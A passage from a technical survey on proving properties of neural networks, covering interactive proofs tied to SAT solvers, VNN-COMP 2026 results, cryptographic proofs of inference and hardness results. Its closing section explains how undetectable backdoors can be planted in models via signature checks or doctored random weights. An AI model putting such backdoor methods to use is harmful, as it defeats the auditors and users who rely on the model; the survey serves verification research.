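Programs that decide satisfiability rarely try every assignment. They can often show that a formula with thousands of variables is unsatisfiable, although they still take exponential time in the worst case. A prover that could use such a program's work would avoid the exhaustive check whenever the program does.

If the program's run were treated as the computation T and proved with a doubly-efficient protocol, the verifier's running time might no longer be polynomial in the length of the formula. It would grow with the memory or the depth of the computation. These programs can fill their memory with exponentially many intermediate results, and each step may depend on the last.

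Czerner and colleagues therefore look for protocols that are competitive with a particular algorithm, meaning that on every input the prover's running time is at most the algorithm's multiplied by a polynomial in the input's length. The verifier must also run in time polynomial in that length, even if the algorithm takes exponential time.

### Decision diagrams that answer the verifier's questions

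Couillard and colleagues built the first such protocol on binary decision diagrams (BDDs), which represent Boolean functions as graphs. Each node tests one variable and has one edge for 0 and one for 1, and every path ends at "true" or "false". Identical parts of the graph are merged, so a BDD can be much smaller than a truth table. For example, a truth table for whether the number of 1s among 320 bits is odd has 2^320 rows, but its BDD has only one node for the first bit and two for each of the others.

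A BDD also directly provides the values that the verifier asks for at points other than 0 and 1. If a node asks for x and leads to the polynomial u when x is 0 and to v when x is 1, its own polynomial is

(1 − x)u + xv.

Every variable in the resulting polynomial has degree at most 1, so it is the fully reduced polynomial of the function. The prover can evaluate it at any point by working through the nodes once. For example, suppose a function of three bits is true when the number of 1s is odd, and the verifier asks for the polynomial's value at (3, 2, 5). After one bit the value is 3. After two it is (1 − 2) × 3 + 2 × (1 − 3) = −7, and after three it is (1 − 5) × (−7) + 5 × (1 + 7) = 68. With 320 bits, this takes a few hundred steps.

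In the gate-by-gate protocol, the verifier also asks about polynomials in which only some of the variables have been reduced. Couillard and colleagues found that the prover already has these too. To combine the BDDs for a gate's two inputs, the standard algorithm starts with the pair of top nodes and repeatedly splits pairs on the next variable until only constants are left. If the algorithm handles one variable at a time across the whole graph, the unfinished graph after each variable represents one of the partly reduced polynomials.

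The prover obtains all the polynomials while it solves the problem, and then only has to evaluate them at the verifier's points. If the BDD algorithm takes time T on a circuit with n variables and |C| gates, answering the verifier's questions takes about n × T steps, or about T with caching. The verifier takes about n² × |C| steps.

Couillard and colleagues implemented the protocol in a program called blic and tested it on 172 quantified Boolean formulas from a 2022 solver competition, with a limit of ten minutes each. It solved 96, while CAQE, a leading solver that provides no certificates, solved 98. The prover's side of the protocol had an overhead of 2.8 times over computing the BDDs. The abstract gives an error probability of 10^−10 or less, but the experimental section gives up to 10^−8.9. Repeating the check squares the probability, so the difference matters little.

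They also tested blic on formulas that describe a domino-placing game. On the largest unsatisfiable one, the comparison with PGBDDQ, another BDD solver that writes ordinary certificates, was:

| | blic | PGBDDQ |
|---|---|---|
| Solving and preparing the proof | 25 seconds | 4,827 seconds |
| Data for the verifier | 133 MiB | 7,468 MiB |
| Checking | 1 second | 5,464 seconds |

Part of this difference comes from the implementations, since PGBDDQ and its checker are written in Python and use text files, while blic is written in C++. The advantage also disappeared on two families of formulas with many variables and very small BDDs, where the certificate is short but the protocol still has to go through every variable.

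The approach depends on the BDD at every gate being small. For a true universal claim, the final BDD is always a single node, "false", but earlier ones may be huge. Multiplication is a well-known problem because the BDD for the middle bit of a product grows exponentially with the length of the two numbers, whatever the order of the variables. This suggests that the approach would work poorly for transformers, which multiply computed values with each other throughout.

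### Proofs that eliminate one variable at a time

Most modern satisfiability solvers use resolution instead of BDDs. Resolution derives "A or B" from the clauses "x or A" and "not x or B", because at least one of A and B must hold whether x is true or false. The Davis-Putnam procedure, from 1960, resolves every clause that contains x with every clause that contains "not x", discards the originals, and goes on to the next variable. If an empty clause remains at the end, the formula is unsatisfiable.

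In the four-clause example, eliminating x gives "y or y", "y or not y", "not y or y" and "not y or not y". Clean-up leaves only "y" and "not y", and eliminating y then gives the empty clause.

To turn this into an interactive proof, Czerner and colleagues needed a polynomial operation that corresponds to eliminating a variable. The usual arithmetisation doesn't allow one, because it mixes clauses containing x with those containing "not x". Their arithmetisation replaces x by 1 − x and "not x" by x³, multiplies the literals within each clause, and adds the products. On 0/1 inputs, the sum is the number of false clauses, so it is 0 exactly when the formula is satisfied.

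For any one variable x, the polynomial now has the form a₃x³ + a₁x + a₀. The clauses with "not x" contribute only to a₃, so they stay separate from those with x. Eliminating x gives the new polynomial

−a₃a₁ + a₁ + a₀.

The clean-up follows a similar rule, which replaces x⁶ and x⁴ with x³, and x² with x. "Not x" has to be x³ because "x or x" becomes (1 − x)², which contains an x² that has to turn into x. If "not x" were x², the same rule would turn it into x as well.

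The prover first runs the procedure forwards. The verifier then checks it backwards, starting from the claim that the last polynomial is 1, for one empty clause. If the arithmetic is modulo a prime above 1,000, one possible exchange for the four-clause formula is:

| Step being checked | Prover sends | Verifier applies the rule and gets | Draw | New claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elimination of y | Y³ − Y + 1 | 1 | y = 2 | The value is 7 |
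| Clean-up of y | Y⁶ − 2Y⁴ + 2Y³ + Y² − 2Y + 1 | Y³ − Y + 1, which is 7 at y = 2 | y = 3 | The value is 625 |
| Elimination of x | 25X³ − 25X + 25 | 625 | x = 2 | The value is 175 |

The last claim is about the original formula at x = 2 and y = 3. The verifier adds up the four clauses, gets 2 − 27 − 16 + 216 = 175, and accepts.

A single elimination can create a very large number of clauses, but the verifier handles all of them in one message, a polynomial of degree at most 6. A formula with n variables takes n(n + 1)/2 steps, however long the resolution proof is. If the field has q elements, the chance of error is at most 6/q per step.

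Czerner and colleagues tested their program, icdp, on 108 unsatisfiable formulas that are hard for many solvers. One family encodes the impossible task of placing pigeons in too few holes without sharing. With a limit of 20 minutes, icdp solved 79 of the 108. The table compares the results with those for blic:

| | blic | icdp |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | BDDs | Davis-Putnam |
| Solved | 96 of 172 | 79 of 108 |
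| Extra time for the prover | 2.8 times | Nearly a constant factor |
| Verifier's time | About 1 second on the largest domino formulas | At most 0.2 milliseconds |
| Chance of error | At most 10^−8.9 | Not reported, only the general bound |

For 50 variables and a 61-bit prime like the one in blic, the general bound for icdp would be about 3 × 10^−15. The prover's memory use grows faster than its running time, roughly with the square of the memory the procedure needs alone, because the verifier asks about the intermediate formulas in reverse order and the prover has to keep them all.

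Czerner and colleagues estimate that the classical protocol's prover, which tries every assignment, could handle at most 33 variables in 20 minutes. icdp managed more than 50, but kissat, a modern solver, was about 100,000 times faster than icdp on the same formulas. The verifier was still faster than the standard checker for kissat's certificates, which took up to 347 milliseconds, although a newer certificate format might remove that advantage.

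### What modern solvers still lack

Programs like kissat use clause learning. They guess values for some variables, and when the guesses lead to a contradiction, they add a clause that rules out the combination responsible. Czerner and colleagues say their technique does not extend to this method. The number of steps is probably part of the reason. Davis-Putnam groups its resolutions into a few large operations on the whole formula, and the verifier can check each in one round. A clause-learning solver derives clauses one by one, possibly millions of them, and a round for each would take as long as reading the certificate.

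Two papers continue this work. *iSMC* (2026) applies interactive certification to a BDD-based model checker, a program that tests whether a system such as a hardware design can reach a forbidden state. *A Multi-Prover Interactive Protocol for Certification of Resolution Refutations* (2026) is closer to modern solvers, because the clauses they learn follow from earlier ones by resolution. Its verifier queries more than one prover about the refutation and runs in time polynomial in the size of the formula, not the size of the certificate.

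Multi-prover proofs normally require provers that cannot communicate, so that the verifier can compare their answers. A client who rents a single server cannot guarantee this. No single-prover protocol seems to be competitive with clause learning yet.

Neural networks raise further problems. A circuit can be written as clauses with one variable per gate, but for a circuit with a billion gates, the Davis-Putnam protocol would then take about 5 × 10^17 steps even with a perfect prover. Many tools for ReLU networks also combine linear programming with a search over activation patterns instead of using clauses, as in Sälzer and Lange's certificates. Neither blic nor icdp covers linear programming.

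When a competitive protocol exists, it saves the client from downloading and reading the certificate. Czerner and colleagues report that the largest certificates at recent solver competitions approach a terabyte, and that extreme cases reach hundreds of terabytes. At one gigabit per second, 200 terabytes take more than 18 days to download. In the icdp experiments, the prover's messages grew only as the fifth root of the resolution proof's size. If that trend continued far beyond the sizes tested, the prover could send a few kilobytes of messages instead of a petabyte proof.

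The client also has less software to trust, since the verifier in icdp is about 100 lines long. But the server still has to find the refutation before it can answer any questions, so it cannot prove the result if its solver runs out of time.

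## What proving costs today and at the size of frontier models

Verification tools for neural networks also run out of time, and an annual competition, VNN-COMP, records how often. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports the latest results, from July 2026. The main track had 13 tools and 3,373 instances. Each instance consists of a network, a region of allowed inputs, a definition of a bad output and a time limit. A tool can prove that no allowed input makes the network give a bad output, return a counterexample or give up. The time limits average between 20 seconds and 20 minutes, depending on the benchmark. Most tools ran on a single graphics processor (GPU) with 24 gigabytes of memory.

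### What verification tools can settle

The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, proved 1,982 claims and refuted 1,182. The organisers rejected one of its answers, and it reached no answer on the remaining 208.

Like most of the leading tools, α,β-CROWN uses bound propagation. It starts from the range of each input and computes, layer by layer, a range that must contain each node's value. If the range for the output contains no bad value, this proves the claim for the whole region.

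The expression that caps a clause's sum in Wurm's clause-counting network, ReLU(s) − ReLU(s − 1), shows how this can fail. Suppose that s lies between 0 and 2 and that an output above 1.5 is bad. The first term is at most 2 and the second is at least 0, so a tool that treats them separately can only conclude that the output is at most 2. In fact it never exceeds 1. The tool can then split on whether the second node is active:

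- If s is at most 1, the second node is inactive and the output is s, which is at most 1.
- If s is above 1, both nodes are active and the output is s − (s − 1) = 1.

The two cases cover every value of s. Tools such as α,β-CROWN track linear functions of the inputs instead of plain ranges, which tightens the bounds and reduces the number of splits. But each split can double the number of cases, so in the worst case the tool checks all the activation patterns that Sälzer and Lange used as certificates.

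A tool that keeps splitting for as long as necessary is complete, meaning that it can settle every claim about a ReLU network given unlimited time. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) notes that verifiers usually give up completeness to handle large networks, so they sometimes return "unknown" for a true claim. One entrant, SuperSimple, never splits. It proved 544 claims, a little over a quarter of the winner's total, but it also ran without a GPU.

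The table gives the results of α,β-CROWN on six of the 24 benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Free inputs | Allowed inputs | Proved | Refuted | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu (aircraft collision warnings) | 13,000 | 5 | Ranges of flight states | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| SAT ReLU (logical formulas) | 100 to 35,000 | 2 to 100 | All values from 0 to 1 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| ViT (small vision transformers) | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | Close to one image | 123 | 0 | 77 |
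| Traffic signs (weights of +1 or −1) | 0.9 to 1.7 million | 2,700 to 12,000 | Close to one image | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| CIFAR-100 (image classifiers) | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | Close to one image | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| VGGNet-16 (image classifier) | 138 million | Up to 150,528 | Close to one image | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 claims about the largest network in the competition, which has 138 million parameters, but it left 77 of 200 claims unsettled for vision transformers about 2,000 times smaller. Attention multiplies computed values together, and these products are harder to bound than a ReLU node. The designers of the transformer benchmark had already cut the number of layers and heads to make verification possible. They had also removed every instance that a simple bound could prove, so the 200 claims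 are a deliberately difficult selection.

Verification has become much faster on a fixed set of problems. When researchers first checked the ACAS Xu networks, proofs took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026, three tools settled all 186 instances within a limit of 116 seconds per instance.

The SAT ReLU benchmark uses the kind of network that appears in the hardness proofs. Each network encodes a random 3-SAT formula with up to 100 variables, which can have 2^100, or about 10^30, assignments. Four tools settled all 100 instances, with a limit of about 100 seconds per instance. This is consistent with coNP-completeness, because 100 variables is small for a modern satisfiability solver.

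### Small regions and large ones

For most of the larger networks in the competition, the claims concern a small region around one image. In the transformer benchmark, each colour value may change by 1/255, which is one step on the usual 8-bit scale. An image of 32 × 32 pixels has 3,072 colour values, and each can stay the same or move one step up or down, so the region contains up to 3^3,072 images (more than 10^1,465). A successful proof covers all of them and takes at most 100 seconds.

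Even so, the region is only about one part in 10^5,932 of all possible images of that size, so nobody could prove a claim about every image by covering the whole space with such regions. The competition includes claims about an entire input space, but for networks with far fewer inputs. In one benchmark, the task is to determine whether a safety certificate for a control system holds in every state, and the networks have between two and six inputs and at most about 4,000 parameters.

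Only one benchmark in the main track involves language. A language model turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, and a network with about 4,000 parameters classifies the list. The tools verify only the classifier. Each claim covers a box of inputs that contains the lists for several rewordings of one sentence. α,β-CROWN proved 418 of these claims and refuted the other 662.

*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) comes closer to a working language model. It certifies statements about the attention heads in the first two layers of GPT-2, a 124-million-parameter model OpenAI released in 2019. Each certificate holds for a small neighbourhood of one input, and the check takes about a second per sample in the first layer. The certificates cover what happens inside those two layers, not the text the model produces.

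### Time-outs and unchecked verdicts

A benchmark introduced in 2026 uses image classifiers trained to be easy to certify. Its designer first ran α,β-CROWN on 60,000 claims about six of these networks, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per claim. α,β-CROWN timed out on 2,994 claims, or about 5%, and on 14% of those about one wide network. The time-outs used almost 35 days of computing. The competition then used 60 of the claims, including 18 that had timed out, and the winner settled 38 of the 60.

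The tools do not have to supply evidence when they report that no counterexample exists. If two tools give different answers, the one that reported a counterexample has to produce it, and the organisers run the network on that input. A false report of a proof therefore goes unnoticed unless another tool finds a counterexample. A tool called ACT reported proofs of all 200 claims about the vision transformers, 77 more than the overall winner. The benchmark's designers had filtered out nearly all instances with counterexamples, and they warn that the benchmark may not reveal unsound tools. The organisers rejected ten of ACT's answers on other benchmarks.

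Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. Vibecheck, which placed second, had no rejected answers. Its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming assistant. A regulator might hesitate to rely on such a program's verdict alone, and would not have to if the program also produced a checkable proof. Ladner and colleagues list mandatory proofs of true claims as a long-term goal for the competition. For now, its results measure how much work it takes to find an answer, but not how much it takes to convince someone else that the answer is right.

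### Short proofs from an understanding of the network

A proof about a network can also start from an explanation of how the network works. Mechanistic interpretability is the study of the steps by which a trained network computes its output. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross and colleagues (2024) turned such explanations into proofs about small transformers. Each transformer has a single layer containing only attention heads and is trained on Max-of-K, a task in which it reads K numbers and has to output the largest.

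*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the general method. A program takes the network's weights and an explanation of how the network works, and computes a guaranteed lower bound on the network's accuracy. The computation serves as the proof, so its running time measures the proof's length. A good proof is short and gives a bound close to the true accuracy.

These two aims conflict. With K = 4 and 64 possible numbers, running the network on all 64^4 inputs, or about 16.8 million, gives its exact accuracy. Now suppose the network can be explained in two steps, in which attention picks out the largest number and the network then copies it to the output. A proof could check the first step for each of the 4,096 pairs of numbers and the second step for each number separately, which would make it thousands of times shorter. But the proof has to assume the worst about any combination it does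 not check. It might have to allow for the weakest attention and the poorest copying occurring on the same input, even if they never do. The accuracy it guarantees would then be lower than the true accuracy.

Gross and colleagues found that a better understanding of the network allowed more efficient proofs, and that tighter bounds indicated more faithful explanations. They could do little to shorten the part of the proof about what the attention head copies to the output. The main obstacle was what they call "compounding structureless errors". An explanation never accounts for every weight exactly, so the proof has to assume that the unexplained remainder does the greatest possible harm. These worst-case errors compound at each step. If each of 100 layers increased the uncertainty by 10%, the total would grow almost 14,000-fold.

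*Evaluating Explanations* lists two later papers that use the same method, by Wu and colleagues (2024) and Jaburi and colleagues (2025). Gross and colleagues leave larger models with more kinds of layers to future work. They also suggest replacing guaranteed bounds with heuristic estimates of typical behaviour. This would keep worst cases from accumulating, but it would no longer prove anything about every input.

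These proofs guarantee a bound only on average performance over a distribution of inputs. In the example with 16.8 million equally likely inputs, a proof of 99.9% accuracy would still allow almost 17,000 wrong answers. To show that the model makes no mistakes at all, a proof would have to establish accuracy above 1 − 1/64^4. The shorter proofs save time by giving up this precision.

### Proofs that one run was correct

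Cryptographic proofs already exist for much larger models, but they only show which model the provider ran. A customer who pays for a particular language model sees only the answers, so the provider could save money by running a smaller one. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reviews systems for producing such proofs.

The provider first publishes a commitment, a short fingerprint that fixes the model's weights without revealing them. It then proves that each output comes from running the committed model on the customer's input. Each entry in a product of two matrices is a sum, so the sum-check protocol can prove matrix multiplications. For functions such as the exponential, the prover shows that each input and output appear together in a table of correct values. Many of these systems replace the verifier's random draws with a hash function. The proof is then a file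 that anyone can check, and its soundness depends on cryptographic assumptions.

Xia and colleagues report most of the figures in the table. Those for the 7-billion-parameter model come from *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), and the size of the zkGPT proof comes from *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (2025). The hardware and input lengths differ between rows, so the figures are only roughly comparable.

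| System | Model | Time to prove | Proof size |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkGPT | GPT-2 | 21.8 seconds per run | About 101 kB |
| DeepProve | Gemma 3, 270 million parameters | 0.69 to 0.94 seconds per token | Not given |
| zkLLM | Llama 2, 7 billion | 388 seconds per run | 183 kB |
| zkLLM | Llama 2, 13 billion | 803 seconds for 2,048 tokens | Under 200 kB |
| Attestable | Gemma 4, 31 billion | 0.019 seconds per token | 4.4 to 7.9 MiB |

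The verifier needs only 2.36 seconds to check a proof for the model with 7 billion parameters. Xia and colleagues report that proving one step of fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) takes about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. A rough calculation for zkLLM gives a similar or somewhat higher factor. A model with 13 billion parameters performs about 5 × 10^13 operations on 2,048 tokens. The GPU in the zkLLM test could in principle do these in about 0.2 seconds, but the proof took 803 seconds.

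Xia and colleagues give several reasons for the overhead. GPUs are fastest at arithmetic on 8-bit or 16-bit numbers, but a proof may use 256-bit field elements. The prover also has to account for every intermediate value in the network. In one fine-tuning step for a 7-billion-parameter model, these values and the related data total about 2.9 terabytes of GPU memory, so the prover has to work through the layers one at a time.

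The overhead may be smaller for larger models. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) measured the time to prove some of a model's operations on 512 tokens. When the number of parameters grew 104-fold, from 125 million to 13 billion, the proving time grew only 8.3-fold, from 15.7 to 130.6 seconds. In the models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters, more than half of that time was spent on softmax, the function that turns attention scores into weights. The time for softmax depends more on the number of attention heads and the length of the text than on the number of parameters.

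Older estimates for long answers are probably too high. *DiFR* (2025) cites a calculation that proving a 2,000-token answer from the 13-billion-parameter Llama model would take 18 days, plus 23 days for commitments. This assumes a separate proof and a new commitment for each token. One commitment should be enough, because the weights do not change between tokens. Once the whole response is fixed, one pass can cover all its tokens in parallel, so the 803 seconds in the table would be enough for about 2,000 tokens.

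The figure for Attestable is far better than all the others and would allow live conversation, but it comes from a company blog post that has not been peer reviewed. If independent tests confirm it, the overhead estimate of 1,000 will be out of date.

### Why a proof of one run is not enough

A proof of a single run establishes that the network gives output y on input x, but it gives no information about any other input. Suppose a model leaks a secret in response to exactly one prompt. The provider can produce a valid proof of every run on every other prompt. It could even prove the run that leaks, because the proof certifies that the computation was correct, not that its output was acceptable.

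Proving the universal claim this way means proving a run for every allowed input, which is feasible when there are few of them. Feng and Stiller's audit has 4,096 prompts. At 388 seconds per run, the time measured for a model slightly smaller than their 8-billion-parameter one, proving every run would take about 18 days of computing, or a day on twenty machines. The proofs would total about 750 megabytes, and a regulator could check them one after another in less than three hours. The company would also have to prove that the bad-output test found no leak in any response, but this would add little computation because the test only searches a short text for a fixed string.

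Xia and colleagues note that the provers they measured first convert the model to whole numbers or fixed-point numbers. The proof therefore covers only the converted model, and the company would still have to use that version in its product.

### The cost for a frontier model

None of these works estimates the computation needed to prove a universal claim about a frontier model. The estimate below combines published figures with round numbers and is not taken from any source.

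Mistral Large 4, from the French company Mistral, uses about 49 billion of its parameters for each token. Each parameter requires one multiplication and one addition, so a token costs about 10^11 operations. Assume a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, and suppose that the prompt has a fixed opening followed by k tokens that the user can choose freely. There are then 10^(5k) possible prompts. A computer can reuse its work on beginnings that several prompts share, so each prompt adds only about one token's worth of computation. Finding the first token of the model's response to every prompt therefore takes about

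10^(5k) × 10^11 = 10^(5k + 11) operations.

For comparison, Epoch AI estimated that training xAI's Grok 4 took about 5 × 10^26 operations, according to a September 2025 report by the RAND Forecasting Initiative. Newer models may have taken more, but this is a reasonable order of magnitude for the most computing a company might use on one project.

With three free tokens, which are often only two or three words, the exhaustive check takes about 10^26 operations, which is within the budget. With four, it takes about 10^31, or 20,000 times the budget. Checking responses of 1,000 tokens instead of one requires 1,000 times as many operations, which puts even three free tokens over the budget.

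Removing the overhead of a proof completely would let the prover cover only one more free token. A prover that uses 1,000 times as much computation as the check itself would need about 10^24 operations for two free tokens, which is within the budget, and about 10^29 for three, which exceeds it.

A much better algorithm would not gain many more. Suppose that a prover could somehow halve the exponent, so that the number of steps grew with the square root of the number of prompts. Williams's single-message protocol achieves this for the verifier but not for the prover. The cost without overhead would then be about 10^(2.5k + 11), and the longest prompts within the budget would be:

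| Prover | No overhead | Overhead of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Tries every prompt | 3 free tokens | 2 free tokens |
| Exponent halved | 6 free tokens | 5 free tokens |

Halving the exponent would double the number of free tokens a prover can cover, up to rounding. For satisfiability, this would be a major result because it would refute the strong exponential time hypothesis, but it would only extend a proof about a language model from a short phrase to a slightly longer one. More computation doesn't help much either. With a million times as much, a prover that tries every prompt could cover four free tokens instead of three.

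Real prompts are far longer. With 1,000 free tokens there are 10^5,000 possible prompts, and the budget is still about 10^27 operations. Even if every operation completed a step of the proof, each step would have to rule out bad outputs for more than 10^4,970 prompts on average. Faster hardware or more efficient cryptography would not change this meaningfully. A proof about long prompts is possible only if the network has some structure that lets the prover handle enormous sets of inputs at once.

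Numbers this large don't by themselves make a proof infeasible. The tools in VNN-COMP handle more than 10^1,465 images in 100 seconds, because the images are nearly identical and the network treats them in nearly the same way. The prompts in a universal claim need not resemble one another, but a proof can sometimes still cover them quickly. In its simplest case, Feng and Stiller's method for transformers with one global attention head would cover all 10^5,000 prompts by comparing 10^8 terms, which an ordinary laptop could do in seconds. A frontier model has many layers of global attention, so its prover would have to find some other structure that reduces the work as much.

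## Whether worst-case results apply to one trained network

The hardness results don't rule out a frontier model having structure of this kind. coNP-completeness is a property of an infinite family of networks, but a company that wants a proof about its product has only one network, and a program that just prints the right answer would decide the claim about it. The hardness proofs also use networks built from logical formulas rather than trained on data. A fast algorithm could work on every network that anyone will ever train without contradicting these theorems, as long as it failed on some of the networks built from formulas. Wurm makes the same point about backdoor detection, where a complete problem "may still have easy instances".

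The lower bound from the exponential time hypothesis (ETH) has the same gap. It implies that hard networks exist for infinitely many n, but it does not identify one, and training might never produce any of them.

### Proof length for a single formula

The time needed to decide a claim means little for a single network, but the length of the shortest proof is still meaningful if the rules of proof are fixed in advance. Otherwise, someone could add the claim as an axiom and prove it in one line.

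The standard example is the pigeonhole formula. For p pigeons and p − 1 holes, it has a variable for each pair of a pigeon and a hole. One clause per pigeon requires that pigeon to be in some hole, and further clauses forbid any two pigeons from sharing a hole. No assignment satisfies the formula. Armin Haken proved in 1985 that every refutation by resolution, the rule behind Davis-Putnam and clause learning, has length exponential in p. Paul Beame and Toniann Pitassi later simplified the proof and obtained an explicit lower bound of about 2^(p/20) clauses.

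Their argument rewrites each statement "pigeon 3 is not in hole 5" as "some other pigeon is in hole 5". A clause is large if, after this rewriting, it mentions at least p²/10 of the possible placements. Some placement occurs in at least a tenth of the large clauses, and fixing that placement makes those clauses true, so they can be removed. If there are fewer than 2^(p/20) large clauses, repeating this step removes them all after placing about a third of the pigeons. The remaining clauses form a refutation for the other two thirds. This is a contradiction, because any refutation for that many pigeons must contain a large clause.

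Refuting the pigeonhole formula for 2,000 pigeons takes at least 2^100 clauses, or about 10^30. This bound applies to a single formula and doesn't depend on any conjecture. Wurm's construction turns the formula into a network of about 8 billion nodes, whose output never reaches the number of clauses in the formula. A prover that follows the Davis-Putnam procedure, as icdp does, cannot prove this in fewer than 10^30 steps. For 100 pigeons, the same bound is only 32 clauses.

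The bound also depends on the proof system. The pigeonhole formulas encode the false claim that, for example, 2,000 pigeons fit into 1,999 holes with one pigeon per hole. Proof systems that add up linear inequalities can refute these formulas by counting, with proofs of polynomial length. If a proof is long in one system, switching to another may therefore shorten it. Showing that every proof system needs very long proofs for some true claims would require proving that NP and coNP differ.

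### A lower bound with actual numbers

A finite set of questions can also have a concrete lower bound on the work needed to decide them. In *Cosmological Lower Bound on the Circuit Complexity of a Small Problem*, Stockmeyer and Meyer proved such a bound for a logical language called WS1S. Its sentences are about whole numbers and finite sets of them, and its only arithmetic operation is adding one. A circuit that decides every WS1S sentence of up to 610 symbols needs at least 10^125 gates, too many to fit in the known universe even if each gate were the size of a proton.

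Such a bound is possible because short sentences in this language can describe enormous computations. There are more functions of a few hundred bits than there are circuits with 10^125 gates, so some of these functions need larger circuits. A short sentence can define one of them, and a small circuit that decides WS1S would then also compute that function.

The theorem covers a fixed, finite range of lengths, so the objection about infinite families does not apply. But the circuit has to decide every sentence in that range. For any single sentence, a circuit that outputs the right constant is enough, and the theorem does not show how many sentences are hard. Nobody has proved a comparable result for neural networks. For problems in NP or coNP, the best proven lower bounds on circuit size are only a small multiple of the input length.

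### Adding noise to the weights

Networks that are hard to verify might exist only through an unlikely coincidence among their weights. The hardness proofs use weights such as 1/2 and 1 that fit together exactly, while training leaves weights that are partly random. Smoothed analysis can test whether this difference matters. An adversary chooses the worst instance, random noise slightly changes every number in it, and the running time is averaged over the noise. Spielman and Teng used this method to explain why the simplex algorithm for linear programming is fast in practice, although some contrived inputs make it very slow.

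In *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, Soltanalian (2026) used smoothed analysis to prove that even with noise on every weight, no verifier that is always right can run in expected polynomial time unless NP is contained in BPP. The noise model replaces each weight or bias q with q + σZ, where Z is an independent draw from the standard normal distribution, then clips the result to between −2 and 2 and rounds it to a fixed number of binary places. The theorem holds for σ = 2^−11, or about 0.0005, whatever the size of the network. It holds even for networks with only one hidden layer, in which each node has at most three inputs.

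The proof uses Håstad's result that it is NP-hard to distinguish satisfiable 3-SAT formulas from those in which every assignment leaves at least a tenth of the m clauses false. Soltanalian's network has four ReLU nodes per clause, and its largest output is a third of the maximum number of clauses that any one assignment can satisfy. This output is m/3 for a satisfiable formula and at most 0.3m for the other kind. A threshold halfway between m/3 and 0.3m leaves a margin of m/60 on each side.

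With 1,000 clauses, the margin is about 16.7. The greatest effects that each parameter's noise could have on the output add up to about 9 on average, so the noise rarely overcomes the margin. The probability that it changes the answer is at most e^(−m/8), which is below 10^−54 in this case. A fast verifier for noisy networks could therefore decide which formulas are satisfiable. Soltanalian acknowledges making substantial use of language models to explore the proof and draft the text, but the main inequality is short enough to check by hand.

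The large margin is essential. In a numerical test, Soltanalian joined several copies of a small network but let only one copy determine whether the claim was true. The noise level at which the argument still guaranteed the answer half the time fell from about 0.0012 for one copy to 0.0000085 for 128 copies. A model that leaks a secret on a single prompt is probably more like this case. Noise in such a model might change whether the universal claim is true, but the claim about the noisy network need not be easier to decide.

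The theorem also does not show that hard networks are common, since it covers only networks close to the adversary's choice. A network for 1,000 clauses has up to 14,004 parameters. A box extending 2^−11 to either side of each parameter fills about one part in 10^46,000 of the space in which all parameters lie between −1 and 1. Training could easily miss every such box. Soltanalian says that the theorem does not predict how long verifiers take on trained networks, and that margins created by training could still make verification easy.

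### Networks with few inputs

A particular network could also be easy to verify because it has few inputs. Suppose a ReLU network has d inputs and ℓ layers, counting the output layer, with at most n nodes in each hidden layer. The network divides its input space into at most about n^((ℓ−1)d) regions and is linear within each one. A verifier can go through the regions and solve a linear program for each.

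*Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* shows that if ETH holds, the exponent must grow with d and, when the number of inputs is fixed, in proportion to ℓ. This simple method is therefore essentially the best possible in the worst case. Estimating the maximum output to within any constant factor is hard in the same way.

The aircraft collision networks in VNN-COMP show how far a trained network can be from this worst case. They have five inputs and six hidden layers of 50 nodes, so the formula allows up to 50^30 regions, or about 10^51. Three tools still settled every claim about them within two minutes each. Either the networks have far fewer regions than the formula allows, or bound propagation handles a great many regions at once.

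For some properties, a low input dimension helps even in the worst case. A layer is injective if different inputs always give different outputs. Froese and colleagues prove that deciding whether a ReLU layer is injective is coNP-complete, but their algorithm takes about (d + 1)^d steps, times a polynomial, where d is the input dimension. With five dimensions and 50 nodes, it explores at most 7,776 branches, compared with a bound of 50^5, or about 312 million, for the earlier method. The algorithm searches for a region in which too few nodes are active to distinguish all inputs. At each step it considers at most d + 1 nodes, and each one it makes active reduces the number of remaining dimensions by one. *Parameterized Hardness* shows that, under standard assumptions, this advantage disappears in deeper networks.

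Researchers often assume that real data lie close to a surface with far fewer dimensions than the input space. If so, that would help in proving a claim about inputs on that surface. But the universal claim covers every allowed input, and someone trying to make a model misbehave has no reason to stay near ordinary data.

### Backdoors that no efficient test detects

People can also deliberately make a network hard to check. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a bank that pays an outside company to train a network for loan decisions. The company plants a backdoor that lets anyone with a secret key get any loan approved by making a tiny change to the application.

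The first construction uses digital signatures, which a secret key produces and a public key checks. The company adds the public-key check to the network. The network then approves the loan if a few unimportant digits of the application form a valid signature of the rest, and otherwise behaves as before. Without the secret key, no efficient algorithm can find even one application on which the altered network and the original differ. This remains true even if the bank has all the weights, although someone who studied them might notice the signature check.

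The second construction hides the backdoor even from someone who reads the weights. It works for networks with one hidden layer, in which each node computes

cos(2π(g · x + b))

for a random vector g and a random number b. Training sets only the weights that combine these cosines. The malicious trainer chooses a secret vector s and draws each g so that g · s is close to a whole number plus one half. Adding s to any input then shifts every cosine by half a period and flips its sign. The sign of their weighted sum flips too, which reverses the decision. Telling the doctored vectors from honest ones is as hard as certain problems about lattices, which also underlie much of modern cryptography. The trainer runs the agreed algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers.

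### What a prover can do without having trained the network

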